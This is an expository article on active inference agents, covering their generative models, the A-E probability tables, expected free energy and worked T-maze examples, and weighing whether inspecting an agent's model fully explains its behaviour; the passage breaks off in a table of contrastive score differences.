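# Explaining the behaviour of active inference agents through their generative models

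## What an active inference agent is and what is claimed about its behaviour

Active inference is a mathematical framework for describing and building agents, which are systems that take in observations and choose actions. It treats both perception and action as problems of probability. An active inference agent uses a probability model of its world to infer the state of that world from its observations. It chooses actions by comparing the outcomes it predicts with the outcomes it prefers. These preferences are also probabilities, and the agent seeks an outcome more strongly the more probable it is under them. Neuroscientists use the framework to simulate human and animal behaviour, and engineers have tried it in robots and software agents. Its proponents also claim that these agents are unusually easy to explain, because anyone can inspect the model to find out why the agent acted.

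The framework comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston at University College London. Maxwell Ramstead, who has written with Friston, outlines its history in the abstract of his *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026) at the University of Twente. Friston first proposed the "free energy principle" as a theory of how the cortex responds to stimuli, then as a theory of the whole brain, and others applied it to immunology, anthropology and artificial intelligence. Ramstead grants that the principle has polarised researchers and in some respects "has yet to live up to the hype". Roughly, it holds that any system that keeps itself in balance with its surroundings must minimise a quantity called free energy. Active inference does not need this principle, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) separates the two. The paper traces the free energy used here to Geoffrey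 Hinton and his collaborators in machine learning, who noticed that approximate probabilistic inference amounts to optimising a quantity with the same form as Helmholtz's free energy in physics.

Early versions of active inference used continuous space and time. Most models of decision-making now use discrete steps and a finite list of possible states. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) lists simulations of this kind, covering addictive choice, visual neglect, hallucinations, reading and the video game Doom. *Geometric Methods for Sampling, Optimisation, Inference and Adaptive Agents* (Barp, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) says that active inference did at least as well as established methods in simple environments, but that nobody had yet scaled it to large problems as far as reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train an agent by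 numerical reward.

### The loop of observing, updating, scoring and acting

In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) illustrate the agent with a version of a T-shaped maze that has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. A coin toss decides which is where. The agent has two moves, and on each it can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that reveals where the cheese is. If it enters an arm on the first move, it stays there and gets the same cheese or shock again on the second. The best plan is to visit the cue first and then go to the cheese.

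At the start the agent gives each side a probability of one half. It scores its three possible moves and goes to the cue. Wilson and colleagues let it look only one step ahead, so it cannot work out that going to the cue will help it get the cheese later. It still goes there because information raises a move's score, as cheese does. At the cue it observes an arrow pointing, say, to the right. It updates its probabilities, scores the moves again, and goes right. Then the cycle would start over.

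Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, stress that the agent never reacts to an observation directly. It uses observations only to correct its beliefs, and it acts on what it believes about the future. This matters for explanation because it means that anyone who knows the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice knows everything the observations contributed to that choice.

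The vocabulary is easiest to learn on the maze. The side that holds the cheese is a *hidden state*, a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. The arrow is an *observation*. The agent's *belief* is its current probability distribution over hidden states, given what it has observed; Da Costa and colleagues warned in 2020 that the word carries none of its everyday psychological sense here. A *policy* is a sequence of future actions, such as "cue, then right". (In reinforcement learning the same word means a rule that leads from situations to actions.)

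The *generative model* is the agent's probability model of its world. It is a joint distribution over hidden states and observations that specifies how the states give rise to the observations. The paper *pymdp* (2022), which describes a software library for such agents, explains that the model is called generative because one can sample from it to generate imaginary sequences of observations. The model usually takes the form of a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), which proceeds in steps. Each hidden state depends only on the previous state and the latest action, and each observation depends only on the current hidden state.

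The generative model belongs to the agent and may be wrong about the world. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) therefore distinguishes it from the "generative process", which is how the environment actually works. Da Costa and colleagues (2020) go further, noting that the hidden states in an agent's model may have no counterpart outside it. If the cue in the maze breaks so that the arrow always points right, an agent that still models the cue as reliable will confidently follow it into the shock half the time. The agent's model still correctly explains this action, even though it is wrong about the maze.

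### The probability behind the loop

To do the arithmetic, suppose that the cue is worn and points to the correct arm only four times in five. The agent starts at one half for each side and sees an arrow to the right. *Bayes' rule* gives the new belief:

P(state | observation) = P(observation | state) × P(state) / P(observation)

For "cheese on the right" the top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For "cheese on the left" it is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The arrow's overall probability is the sum, 0.5, so the belief in "right" rises to 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A second, independent reading with the same arrow would raise it from 0.8 to about 0.94.

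*Entropy* measures how uncertain a distribution is. It is the average of the logarithms of the probabilities, weighted by the probabilities themselves, with the sign flipped. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fifty-fifty belief has an entropy of 1 bit, an eighty-twenty belief about 0.72 bits, and a certain belief 0 bits. Visiting the worn cue therefore removes about 0.28 bits of uncertainty, whichever way the arrow points, while visiting the perfect cue of Wilson and colleagues removes the whole bit. The expected reduction in entropy from visiting a cue is the *information gain* of that visit.

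The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each possibility, weighted by the first distribution. From the updated belief (0.8, 0.2) to the original one (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.28 bits. In the other direction it is 0.32 bits. Because the order matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

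In a maze with two hidden states Bayes' rule takes one line. In a complicated model the bottom of the fraction requires a sum over every possible sequence of states under every policy, which soon becomes unmanageable. The agent then settles for an approximate belief, Q, and adjusts it until a quantity called *variational free energy* is as low as possible:

F = D[ Q(state) ‖ P(state | observation) ] − log P(observation)

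Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the approximate belief and the exact one. The second part is the *surprise* of the observation, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Changing Q does not change the surprise, so lowering F by changing Q brings Q closer to the exact belief. The agent can do this without knowing the exact belief, because F can also be computed from Q and the generative model alone. In the maze, an agent that sees the arrow and keeps its fifty-fifty belief has a free energy of 0.32 + 1 = 1.32 bits. If it moves to eighty-twenty, the divergence falls to zero and the free energy reaches its minimum of 1 bit.

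Variational free energy concerns observations that the agent already has. For actions it has not yet taken, the usual scheme adds a second quantity, *expected free energy*, which scores each policy, with lower scores being better. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* instead derives perception and action from a single divergence and drops expected free energy. However, the claim about explanation developed around the usual scheme.

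### The claim

In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) state that claim in its most general form. They look for a principled alternative to a common practice in reinforcement learning, where designers often add curiosity bonuses to the reward because reward alone makes the agent explore too little. Two models specify their agent. The prediction model gives the probabilities of hidden states and observations given the agent's actions, and the preference model encodes what the agent seeks as probabilities. Expected free energy is the sum of *risk*, how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred ones, and *ambiguity*, how uncertain observations would remain even if the hidden state were known. Keeping risk low leads the agent to pursue what it prefers (exploitation), while keeping ambiguity low leads it to places where observations distinguish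 one state from another (exploration).

From this, and from a derivation that rests on assumptions about the physics of agents, they conclude that all behaviour under active inference can be explained as a mixture of exploration and exploitation, and that "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model". They also argue that active inference is a recipe for safe decision-making by machines, because a user can write an agent's goals and commitments into the world model.

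The part about the mixture is easier to accept, since it follows from a score that is itself a sum of two such terms. An auditor would rely on the part about differences, which other proponents have stated more strongly. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) write in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because one has direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how it updates them. Wilson and colleagues hold that when an agent behaves unexpectedly, the fault lies in its beliefs, preferences or modelling assumptions, and never in the decision mechanism. But they also mention that an agent in their own maze might skip the cue because it "performs erroneous inference or learning". That fault is in the computation, and it could occur even if the agent's model is sound.

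Some of the people who make this case had a commercial stake in it. The 2023 paper lists an affiliation with VERSES, a company that developed and sold agent software along these lines, for all seven authors, including Friston and Ramstead. In a newsletter, VERSES (2025) named Friston as its chief scientist and announced that a large investment firm had upgraded to the enterprise version of its product, Genius. VERSES (2026) announced in June that it would end its AI research and development for lack of capital, and that it had accepted Friston's resignation. That commercial stake doesn't affect whether the mathematics is right, but it is a reason to give extra weight to tests by people outside the group.

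The builder of an active inference agent labels the parts of its model, for example "probability that the cheese is on the right" or "how much the agent wants cheese". The weights of a neural network trained end to end have no such labels, because the network learns to turn raw inputs into actions by adjusting many numerical weights until it performs well. The network may keep track of where the cheese is and pursue it, but researchers have to search for whatever represents the cheese's location or the network's desire for it, and may be mistaken about what they find. Albarracin and colleagues consider the labels the main advantage over black-box methods, since a reader can see from the model's structure what each factor contributes. This advantage depends on the labels being accurate, which is easier to ensure for a maze with two hidden states than for a model that the agent has learned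 for itself.

### Three readings of the claim

The sentence about differences in behaviour can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

(a) *Traceability* means that one can follow how a change to the model affects behaviour. Wilson and colleagues point out that if the agent in the maze prefers to see the same observation twice in a row and does not care about cheese, it will skip the cue and go straight into an arm, since the trap guarantees a repeat. One can follow the change from the altered preference, through the scores, to the move. Not every edit will change the action. A slightly stronger preference for cheese, for example, may leave the ranking of the moves as it was, and traceability then requires only that the scores show why the action stayed the same. An experimenter can test traceability directly by editing a model, predicting the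 result and running the agent.

(b) *Completeness* is the claim that two agents with identical generative models and identical histories must act alike in the same circumstances. This is much stronger than traceability, and a single pair of agents that met these conditions but acted differently would refute it. Auditors rely on completeness whenever they approve an agent after inspecting only its generative model. The framework's own definitions give some reason to doubt the claim. For example, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines an agent by five components, of which the generative model is one.

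(c) *Recoverability* means that an observer who sees only the agent's behaviour can infer its models. A psychiatrist who sees only a patient's choices needs this, as does a regulator who has only a log of actions. Completeness is not enough, because it means only that one pair of models cannot produce two behaviours. Recoverability also requires that two different pairs never produce the same behaviour. But different pairs can easily do so in the maze, where an agent that believes the cheese is on the right and prefers cheese will go right, and so will an agent that believes the shock is on the right and prefers shocks.

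*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses the problem of recovering an agent's world model from its behaviour for AI agents in general, whose world models are learned in training rather than designed by an engineer. In its example, an agent must choose between two treatments, a hidden variable determines which one works, and the agent is scored on curing the patient. The agent's choices can reveal its beliefs about the world, and a theorem by Richens and Everitt extends this into a general technique. However, the example assumes that the observer already knows the agent's goal. Someone observing an active inference agent only from outside knows neither its preferences nor its predictions, and has to infer both from the same choices.

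## The prediction model and the preference model

The builder of an active inference agent writes down its models, so there is no need to infer them from the agent's choices. For an agent with discrete states, the models are tables of probabilities, which researchers label A to E. *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) gives the usual meanings. A is the *likelihood*, the probability of each observation in each hidden state. B holds the *transitions*, the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another. C holds the preferences over observations, and D the initial beliefs about hidden states. E holds the agent's habits, a baseline preference for some policies over others. A, B and D make up the prediction model, C belongs to the preference model, and E fits into neither.

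The meaning of the letters varies between papers. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) uses C for the transitions of a habit and U for preferences, so an inspector should check the definitions before reading the tables.

### Five tables for one maze

This example uses the T-maze of Wilson and colleagues again, with two changes. The agent can now also stay in the middle, where it starts, so it has four actions: stay, go to the cue, enter the left arm, or enter the right arm. The arrow at the cue now points to the cheese with probability *r*, the cue's reliability. As before, the arms are traps and the agent looks one step ahead.

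A hidden state here combines the agent's location with the side of the cheese. That makes eight states, as in the maze of Friston and colleagues. The agent always observes where it is. It also observes a reward outcome (cheese, neutral or shock) and, if it is at the cue, an arrow. A then looks like this:

| Location | Cheese is on the | Reward outcome | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | left or right | neutral | none |
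| Cue | left | neutral | left with probability *r*, otherwise right |
| Cue | right | neutral | right with probability *r*, otherwise left |
| Left arm | left | cheese | none |
| Left arm | right | shock | none |
| Right arm | left | shock | none |
| Right arm | right | cheese | none |

An inspector can read from A what the agent will conclude from any observation. Changing *r* affects both how the agent interprets the arrow and whether it goes to look. At *r* = 0.5 the arrow is uninformative, so the agent has no reason to visit the cue. At *r* = 0 the arrow is always wrong, which makes it as informative as one that is always right, so the agent visits the cue and then enters the arm that the arrow points away from. Someone who saw this without knowing A might think the agent wanted the shock. An inspector can also compare A with the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* treats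 each column of the matrix, which holds the observation probabilities for one hidden state, as the agent's approximation of how the environment produces observations in that state. An inspector with access to the maze can run it many times and check each column.

B contains a table for each action. In this maze, the agent always reaches the place it sets out for, unless it is already in an arm, and the cheese never changes sides. An inspector can read from B what the agent takes to be within its control. If B gave the action "go to the cue" zero probability of leaving the start, the agent would never choose it for the sake of the arrow, however reliable the cue was according to A. B also determines how long information stays useful. Suppose the cheese changes sides between moves with probability 0.1. An agent that has read a worn cue and believes with probability 0.8 that the cheese is on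 the right will expect to find it there at the next step with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

C assigns a probability of 0.6 to cheese, 0.3 to the neutral outcome and 0.1 to shock. The agent has no preference about its location or the arrow. An inspector should look at the ratios between the probabilities. Cheese is twice as probable as the neutral outcome, a difference of 1 bit, while the neutral outcome is three times as probable as shock, a difference of 1.58 bits. An arm with even chances of cheese and shock is therefore worse, on average, than the neutral outcome. If the agent cared only about outcomes, it would stay at the start until it knew more. It enters an arm with even chances only if the information it expects to gain outweighs the risk. Swapping the probabilities of cheese and shock produces an equally competent agent that seeks the shock.

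Friston and colleagues set the logarithms of their preferences to 3 for a reward, 0 for a neutral outcome and −3 for an unrewarded arm. Their agent "expects" a reward about 20 times as often as a neutral outcome (exp(3) ≈ 20) and about 400 times as often as an unrewarded arm. Its preference for reward is much stronger than that of the agent with preferences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

D places the agent at the start with certainty and gives each side of the maze a probability of 0.5. If a designer changes this to 0.9 for the left, the agent skips even a perfect cue and goes straight into the left arm. Friston and colleagues saw experience produce the same change. They ran their agent for 32 trials, left the reward on one side after the first few, and let the agent update D after every trial. For the first 20 trials it went to the cue and then to the reward. After that it mostly went straight to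 the reward. The agent still valued information as before but had little left to find out, though someone who had only watched it might have said that it had lost its curiosity.

E gives each of the four actions a probability of 0.25, so this agent has no habits. If E put enough weight on "enter the left arm", the agent would go left even if A described a perfect cue and D gave it no reason to prefer that side. In the 2016 model, the agent acquires its habits by counting how often it has pursued each policy. A habit in E is a cause of behaviour that is neither a prediction about the world nor a preference for any outcome. This is a problem for Da Costa and colleagues' claim that the prediction model and the preference model completely describe an agent. Friston and colleagues count E as part of the generative model, but then the generative model contains more than those two models. The problem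 does not arise for the agents in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, because their prior over policies comes entirely from expected free energy.

### What the two models must share

The preference model of Da Costa and colleagues is a joint distribution over hidden states and observations, like the prediction model, whereas C is just a short list. If the agent predicts with a POMDP, its preferences take the form of a *hidden Markov model*, which has hidden states and observations but no actions. Both models then contain a likelihood, and Da Costa and colleagues require the two likelihoods to be the same.

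Their formula for expected free energy shows why. It subtracts the logarithm of the probability that the preference model gives to states and observations together. Writing P for the prediction model and P* for the preference model, one can split the result into

risk + average over predicted states of { H[ P(o | s) ] + D[ P(o | s) ‖ P*(o | s) ] }

where *s* is a hidden state, *o* an observation, H the entropy and D the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The entropy term is the ambiguity. The last term is zero if the two likelihoods agree. If they disagree, it adds a cost to every state where they do, and this cost is neither risk nor ambiguity.

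Suppose a designer measures the cue's reliability as 0.8 and enters this value in the prediction model, but leaves an old value of 0.99 in the preference model. Each visit to the cue then adds a penalty of 0.62 bits. The agent may start to avoid the cue, and an explanation in terms of exploration and exploitation would leave out the reason. The agent with preferences 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 cannot have this problem, because its preferences concern only the reward outcome and it has no second likelihood. The requirement still allows the two models to differ about which states are likely, as they must, since an agent whose predictions always matched its preferences would have no reason to act.

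The planning horizon is as much a part of the specification as the five tables, though it appears in none of them. If the cue has a reliability of 0.9, the one-step agent gambles on an arm, because entering an arm resolves all its uncertainty and the cue leaves a little. An agent with the same tables that plans two steps ahead, and allows for what it will have learned by the second, goes to the cue first. The horizon also determines which entries in the tables matter. If a designer removed the traps from B, so that the agent could leave an arm after entering it, the one-step agent would still make the same first move, since it never considers what happens after that move.

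Da Costa and colleagues define both models over whole paths of states and observations, so the models already specify the path's length. In software, the length is often a separate setting, and an auditor who receives the tables without it cannot work out what the agent will do.

### Whether a probability can be a desire

The explanation "It went left because it wanted the cheese and believed the cheese was there" treats a desire and a belief as different things. In the agent, both are probability distributions. If they are really the same kind of thing, this everyday kind of explanation misdescribes the agent, and inspecting the agent loses much of its appeal.

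The Humean theory of motivation holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A belief should change when it does not fit the world, whereas a desire calls for a change in the world. Some proponents of *predictive processing*, the theory that brains work by reducing the errors in their predictions, have tried to explain action without desires. On their view, a hungry rat expects not to be hungry in the future, so it expects to press a lever, and that expectation leads it to press. Critics reply that an agent which only wanted accurate predictions would stay in a dark room, where nothing could surprise it. The usual answer is that some predictions have priority and resist revision. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, call them "first priors". An agent that keeps predicting a full stomach will leave the dark room to make the prediction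 come true.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, object that one prediction cannot do both jobs at once. When someone reaches for a mug, the prediction "my hand is on the mug" can drive the movement only if it outweighs the evidence that the hand is still somewhere else. But giving the prediction more weight gives the evidence less, so the person should lose track of the hand while it moves. Yet people monitor a reaching movement and correct it on the way. The objection is still under discussion, and *Active inference and speech motor control* addresses it for speech movements.

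It has much less force against agents built from separate tables. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, argue that the literature contains two theories with the same name. In the older one, stubborn and optimistic predictions drive action directly. The newer one dates from about 2015 and scores policies by expected free energy. Its agents keep their beliefs about the environment in A and B and their preferred outcomes in C. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent that prefers to see red but is in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere, but C doesn't change. The agent now expects blue and still wants red, which is the separation between belief and desire that the Humean theory requires.

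Some of the framework's founders describe C differently. As Junker and colleagues report, the 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston says that expected free energy replaces value with a prior belief that the agent will realise its preferences. *pymdp* likewise describes goals as a prior in the generative model, and gives the example of a model that assigns a high probability to observing a body temperature of 37 degrees. Junker and colleagues answer that a "belief" in this technical sense need not be a view of how things are, and that a distribution works as a belief or a desire depending on how the agent uses it. The temperature example supports them, because a feverish agent ought to revise the 37 degrees if it is a forecast, but has a reason to cool down if it is a preference.

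Other defenders of active inference accept desires too. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) try to resolve the worry that the mathematics has no term for them in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, and Wilson and colleagues read preferences as desires and posterior distributions as beliefs. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still calls the division unnecessary. He describes a desire as an inference that begins with how the agent's feelings are developing and ends with how much confidence it places in particular actions. This may be a good theory of people, who feel their desires, but someone inspecting an artificial agent can still change C and leave A, B and D alone, or the other way round. Junker and colleagues therefore have the better argument when the aim is to inspect an artificial agent.

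Their argument depends on where C comes from. In a 2021 study by Sajid and others, which Junker and colleagues discuss, the agent learns its preferences by counting the outcomes it has met, much as it learns the rest of its model. When such an agent runs into obstacles more often than it reaches its goal, it comes to prefer the obstacles. C is still a separate table, but it is learned from the same evidence as the beliefs, so the agent's preferences and expectations grow more alike. An inspector could still correctly say that the agent went to the obstacle because it preferred it, but that explanation would be a poor guide to what the designer had intended.

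### Ways of writing a preference

A designer who knows exactly what the agent should want still has several choices to make, the first being whether to define its preferences over observations or over hidden states. An agent that prefers to *observe* cheese would be satisfied by a convincing photograph of cheese if its A gave the same observation for both. An agent that prefers to *be* in the arm with the cheese would not be satisfied by the photograph if it could tell the two situations apart, and it would go to that arm even in the dark, where it would not observe cheese. An auditor can check whether preferences over observations were met by using a log of what the agent received. Preferences over states are harder to check because the agent uses its own A to infer which state it is in, and if A is wrong, the agent may wrongly infer that its preferences have been met.

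*Prior preferences in active inference agents* notes that large applications often give the agent the reward signal from a reinforcement learning task as an extra observation and define the preference over that observation. This is convenient, but explaining what the agent is after then requires explaining what the reward measures.

Preferences can also change from one time step to the next. Suppose the maze agent strongly prefers a neutral outcome on its first move and cheese on its second. It will no longer gamble on an arm at the start, and it will go to the cue if the cue is even slightly informative. The agent looks more careful because the designer made waiting part of its goal, not because it values information more than before.

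Finally, the strength of an agent's preferences can affect its decisions. Doubling every utility changes no decision in standard decision theory, but it can in active inference because, as Friston and colleagues point out, preferences and information have the same units. Doubling the logarithms of the maze agent's preferences means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This preserves the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Yet with a cue of reliability 0.9, the agent that used to gamble on an arm now goes to the cue, because the stakes have doubled while the value of the bit of information that an arm provides has stayed the same.

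### One goal in four versions

Filippo Torresan, Ryota Kanai and Manuel Baltieri tested two of these choices, strength and change over time, in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, published in December 2025. They remark that researchers had hardly studied how the form of the preferences affects an agent. Their agents moved on a three-by-three grid without obstacles, starting in the top left corner with the bottom right corner as their goal. The agents could always observe which tile they were on, but they had to learn B, which describes where each action leads. They also had no record of their past actions and had to infer them from their observations.

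Each episode had five steps, allowing four moves. With four possible actions per move, there are 4⁴ = 256 policies. Only the six that combine two moves down with two moves right reach the goal.

Torresan and colleagues defined the preferences over tiles in four ways. A *hard* preference puts nearly all the probability on one tile, while a *soft* one spreads it out, with more on the tiles closer to the target. They combined each of these with either the final goal alone, applied at every step, or *goal shaping*, which gave the agent a different target tile for each step along a path to the corner. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

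| Preferences | How the agents did |
|---|---|
| Hard, step by step | All ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth on |
| Soft, step by step | Slower to learn; some agents still failed in several episodes after the seventeenth |
| Soft, final goal only | Slow, with a sharp drop near episode 50; afterwards at least 60% succeeded in most episodes |
| Hard, final goal only | Similar, with a milder drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

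Without intermediate targets, agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time at the goal and agents with hard preferences spent 14.2%. Perfect performance would have been 20%, because the shortest path reaches the goal only on the last of the five steps. With ten agents per group, the difference between soft and hard preferences is too small to support a conclusion. The gap between agents with and without intermediate targets is much larger, as one would expect, because a designer who specifies the path has already solved most of the problem.

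The agents with hard step-by-step goals succeeded but learned less about the grid, settling on one of the six successful policies and sticking with it. The agents without intermediate targets made more mistakes, but in time they found all six routes and their B became more accurate. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they did not test this.

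At some point, the agents without intermediate targets gave certain failing policies a better expected free energy than the policies that worked, because the failing policies had low risk. Risk compares the predicted tile with the preferred one at every future step. Suppose a hard preference assigns a probability of 0.92 to the goal and 0.01 to each of the other eight tiles. If the agent is certain that it will be on a tile other than the goal, the risk for that step is 6.64 bits. If it is certain that it will be at the goal, the risk is 0.12 bits. If it has no idea where it will be and predicts all nine tiles with equal probability, the risk is 2.75 bits.

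Over four steps, a familiar policy that reaches the goal has to cross three other tiles first, so its risk is 3 × 6.64 + 0.12, or about 20 bits. A policy whose results are completely unknown to the agent has a risk of 4 × 2.75, or 11 bits, so it looks much better. With a hard target for each step, the policy that follows the path matches the agent's preferences at every step. Its total risk is about 0.5 bits, which is lower than any unfamiliar policy can achieve. Soft targets for each step do not work as well, because the results of the agent's moves are certain and no policy can match a preference that is spread over several tiles.

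Each policy's score also included its variational free energy, which counted against unfamiliar policies, but not always by enough. The agents avoided complete failure only because they chose actions by adding up the support for each action across all policies, instead of following the single best policy.

Such a policy scored well because the agent did not know where it led, but an inspector who saw its low risk would naturally say that the agent chose it because it expected to reach the goal. Torresan and colleagues describe this as an implicit drive to explore that comes from the risk term. This makes the separation between the terms less clear than in Da Costa and colleagues' account, where risk stands for exploitation. The inspector can still trace what happened, as Torresan and colleagues did, but needs the agent's predictions at each step as well as the totals and their labels.

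They also conclude that writing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Soft preferences correspond to frequent rewards, hard preferences to rare ones, and goal shaping to the old practice of rewarding an agent for intermediate steps. Like reward designers, designers of active inference agents therefore face the problem that a goal which is easy to state in words can be written in many ways that lead to different behaviour. All forty agents had the same goal in words, to reach the bottom right corner, so an auditor would need the preferred probability of every tile at every step to tell them apart. Even with those probabilities, the drop near episode 50 would have been hard to foresee, because it also depended on what the agents had not yet learned about the grid.

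## How the two models produce a choice, and how that choice is explained

For each policy, the agent uses its tables to predict the states and observations that would follow, then computes the policy's expected free energy. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy, though some agents sample and so sometimes choose one with a higher value. Any explanation of the agent's move has to start from these values.

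### Two forms of one score

When an agent's preferences concern observations, the expected free energy of a policy is

G = D[ P(o) ‖ P*(o) ] + average over predicted states of H[ P(o | s) ]

Here P(s) and P(o) are the probabilities the agent assigns to states and observations if it follows the policy, and P*(o) is the preferred probability of each observation. The divergence is the risk, and the average entropy is the ambiguity. The ambiguity is zero if each state the agent might reach produces one particular observation with certainty.

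The same quantity has another form that is easier to put into words. E denotes the average over the states and observations predicted under the policy.

1. Written out, the two terms are G = E[ ln P(o) − ln P*(o) ] − E[ ln P(o | s) ].
2. Regrouping gives G = − E[ ln P*(o) ] − E[ ln P(o | s) − ln P(o) ].
3. By Bayes' rule, P(o | s) / P(o) = P(s | o) / P(s), so G = − E[ ln P*(o) ] − E[ ln P(s | o) − ln P(s) ].
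4. The last average is the divergence of the updated belief from the earlier one, averaged over the observations the agent might make. This is the information gain, so G = − E[ ln P*(o) ] − information gain.

The term − E[ ln P*(o) ] is a *preference cost*, which is high when the agent expects outcomes to which it gave a low preferred probability. In the literature, this term with its sign reversed is called "utility", "pragmatic value" or "extrinsic value", and information gain is called "epistemic value" or "intrinsic value". *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) proves the same equality, though one line of the proof has the wrong sign in front of ln p(o | s).

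Step 3 requires exact beliefs. If the agent only approximates P(s | o), the two forms can give different scores. Step 2 also shows that information gain is the entropy of the predicted observation minus the ambiguity, an identity that Wei (2024) states separately in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*. A random arrow is just as hard to predict for an agent that knows where the cheese is as for one that doesn't, so the entropy equals the ambiguity and the gain is zero.

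### When the preferences concern hidden states

Da Costa and colleagues describe an agent with preferences over hidden states. Its ambiguity term is the same, but its risk is D[ P(s) ‖ P*(s) ], the divergence between predicted and preferred states. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, show how this version relates to the one for observations. If the prediction and preference models share a likelihood, the state version is larger by a further divergence, between the agent's beliefs about states after each observation and the preference model's distribution over states given that observation. A divergence is never negative, so the state version is an upper bound on the observation version. The gap can differ between policies, so the two versions may rank policies differently.

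A designer also can't always translate preferences over observations into preferences over states. Champion and colleagues give the example of a sensor with two readings that is right 60% of the time, and an agent that prefers to see the first reading 80% of the time. Even if the world were always in the first state, the first reading would appear only 60% of the time. Solving for the matching state preferences gives values of 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities, so no matching preferences exist.

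The choice of version affects what happens in the T-maze. In this example, each hidden state has a weight of 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, according to whether the agent would find cheese, nothing or a shock there. In natural logarithms, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every move, the state version gives staying at the start a score of 0.511, an arm 0.714 and a perfect cue 0.511, where lower is better. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the cue to staying, and a cue that is even slightly unreliable scores worse. This is because the state version penalises noisy observations but does not reward learning which state the agent is in. Staying at the start incurs no such penalty, since the agent observes nothing there.

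In the maze of van Oostrum and colleagues, the agent sees a random arrow everywhere except at the cue. With state preferences, using a random arrow instead of a blank adds 0.693 to the score of staying and of each arm, and the agent then goes to a perfect cue. With observation preferences, and no preference between arrows, it changes nothing. Under state preferences, then, the agent's move can depend on whether the designer represents "no information" as a blank or as noise, a choice that an inspector would probably not expect to matter.

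### Three agents in the maze

The agents below have preferences over observations, look one step ahead and start out believing that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Agent A has the preferences from the previous section (0.6 for cheese, 0.3 for the neutral outcome and 0.1 for shock) and a perfect cue (*r* = 1). Agent B has the same cue but preferences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Agent C has A's preferences but believes the cue is right only 60% of the time (*r* = 0.6).

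For agent A, the cue always brings a neutral outcome, so its preference term is −ln 0.3 = 1.204. The cue's arrow shows which side the cheese is on, which provides ln 2 = 0.693 of information (one bit, in natural logarithms). The cue's score is therefore 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511. An arm brings cheese or shock with equal probability, so its preference term is the average of −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.1, or 1.407. It provides as much information as the cue, because finding out what is in one arm reveals what is in the other. Staying has the same preference term as the cue but provides no information.

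| Agent | Move | Preference cost | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cue | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| A | Either arm | 1.407 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| A | Stay | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| B | Cue | 1.609 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| B | Either arm | 1.330 | 0.693 | 0.637 |
| B | Stay | 1.609 | 0 | 1.609 |
| C | Cue | 1.204 | 0.020 | 1.184 |
| C | Either arm | 1.407 | 0.693 | 0.714 |
| C | Stay | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

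Each score is the difference between the rounded terms. The agents are indifferent to their location and to the arrow, which adds the same constant to every score. The table omits this constant.

Agent A goes to the cue, while B and C both gamble on an arm. The two arms have equal scores, so the models explain why B and C gamble, but something else must determine which arm they choose.

If A then reads an arrow pointing right, it has nothing left to learn, so the scores depend only on the preference cost. The right arm now scores 0.511, staying or returning to the cue scores 1.204, and the left arm scores 2.303. *Multi-Agent Digital Twins for Strategic Decision-Making using Active Inference* (2026) splits the score in the same way to interpret how policies rank. It describes agents in uncertain environments as usually seeking information first and pursuing their preferences once they are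 more confident, as A does here.

### Why the arm and not the cue?

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "why this and not that?" We can build one from the scores by subtracting the arm's terms from the cue's. This gives the following differences, where a positive number favours the arm.

| Agent | From preference cost | From information gain | Total |
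|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.203 | 0 | −0.203 |
| B | +0.279 | 0 | +0.279 |
| C | −0.203 | +0.673 | +0.470 |

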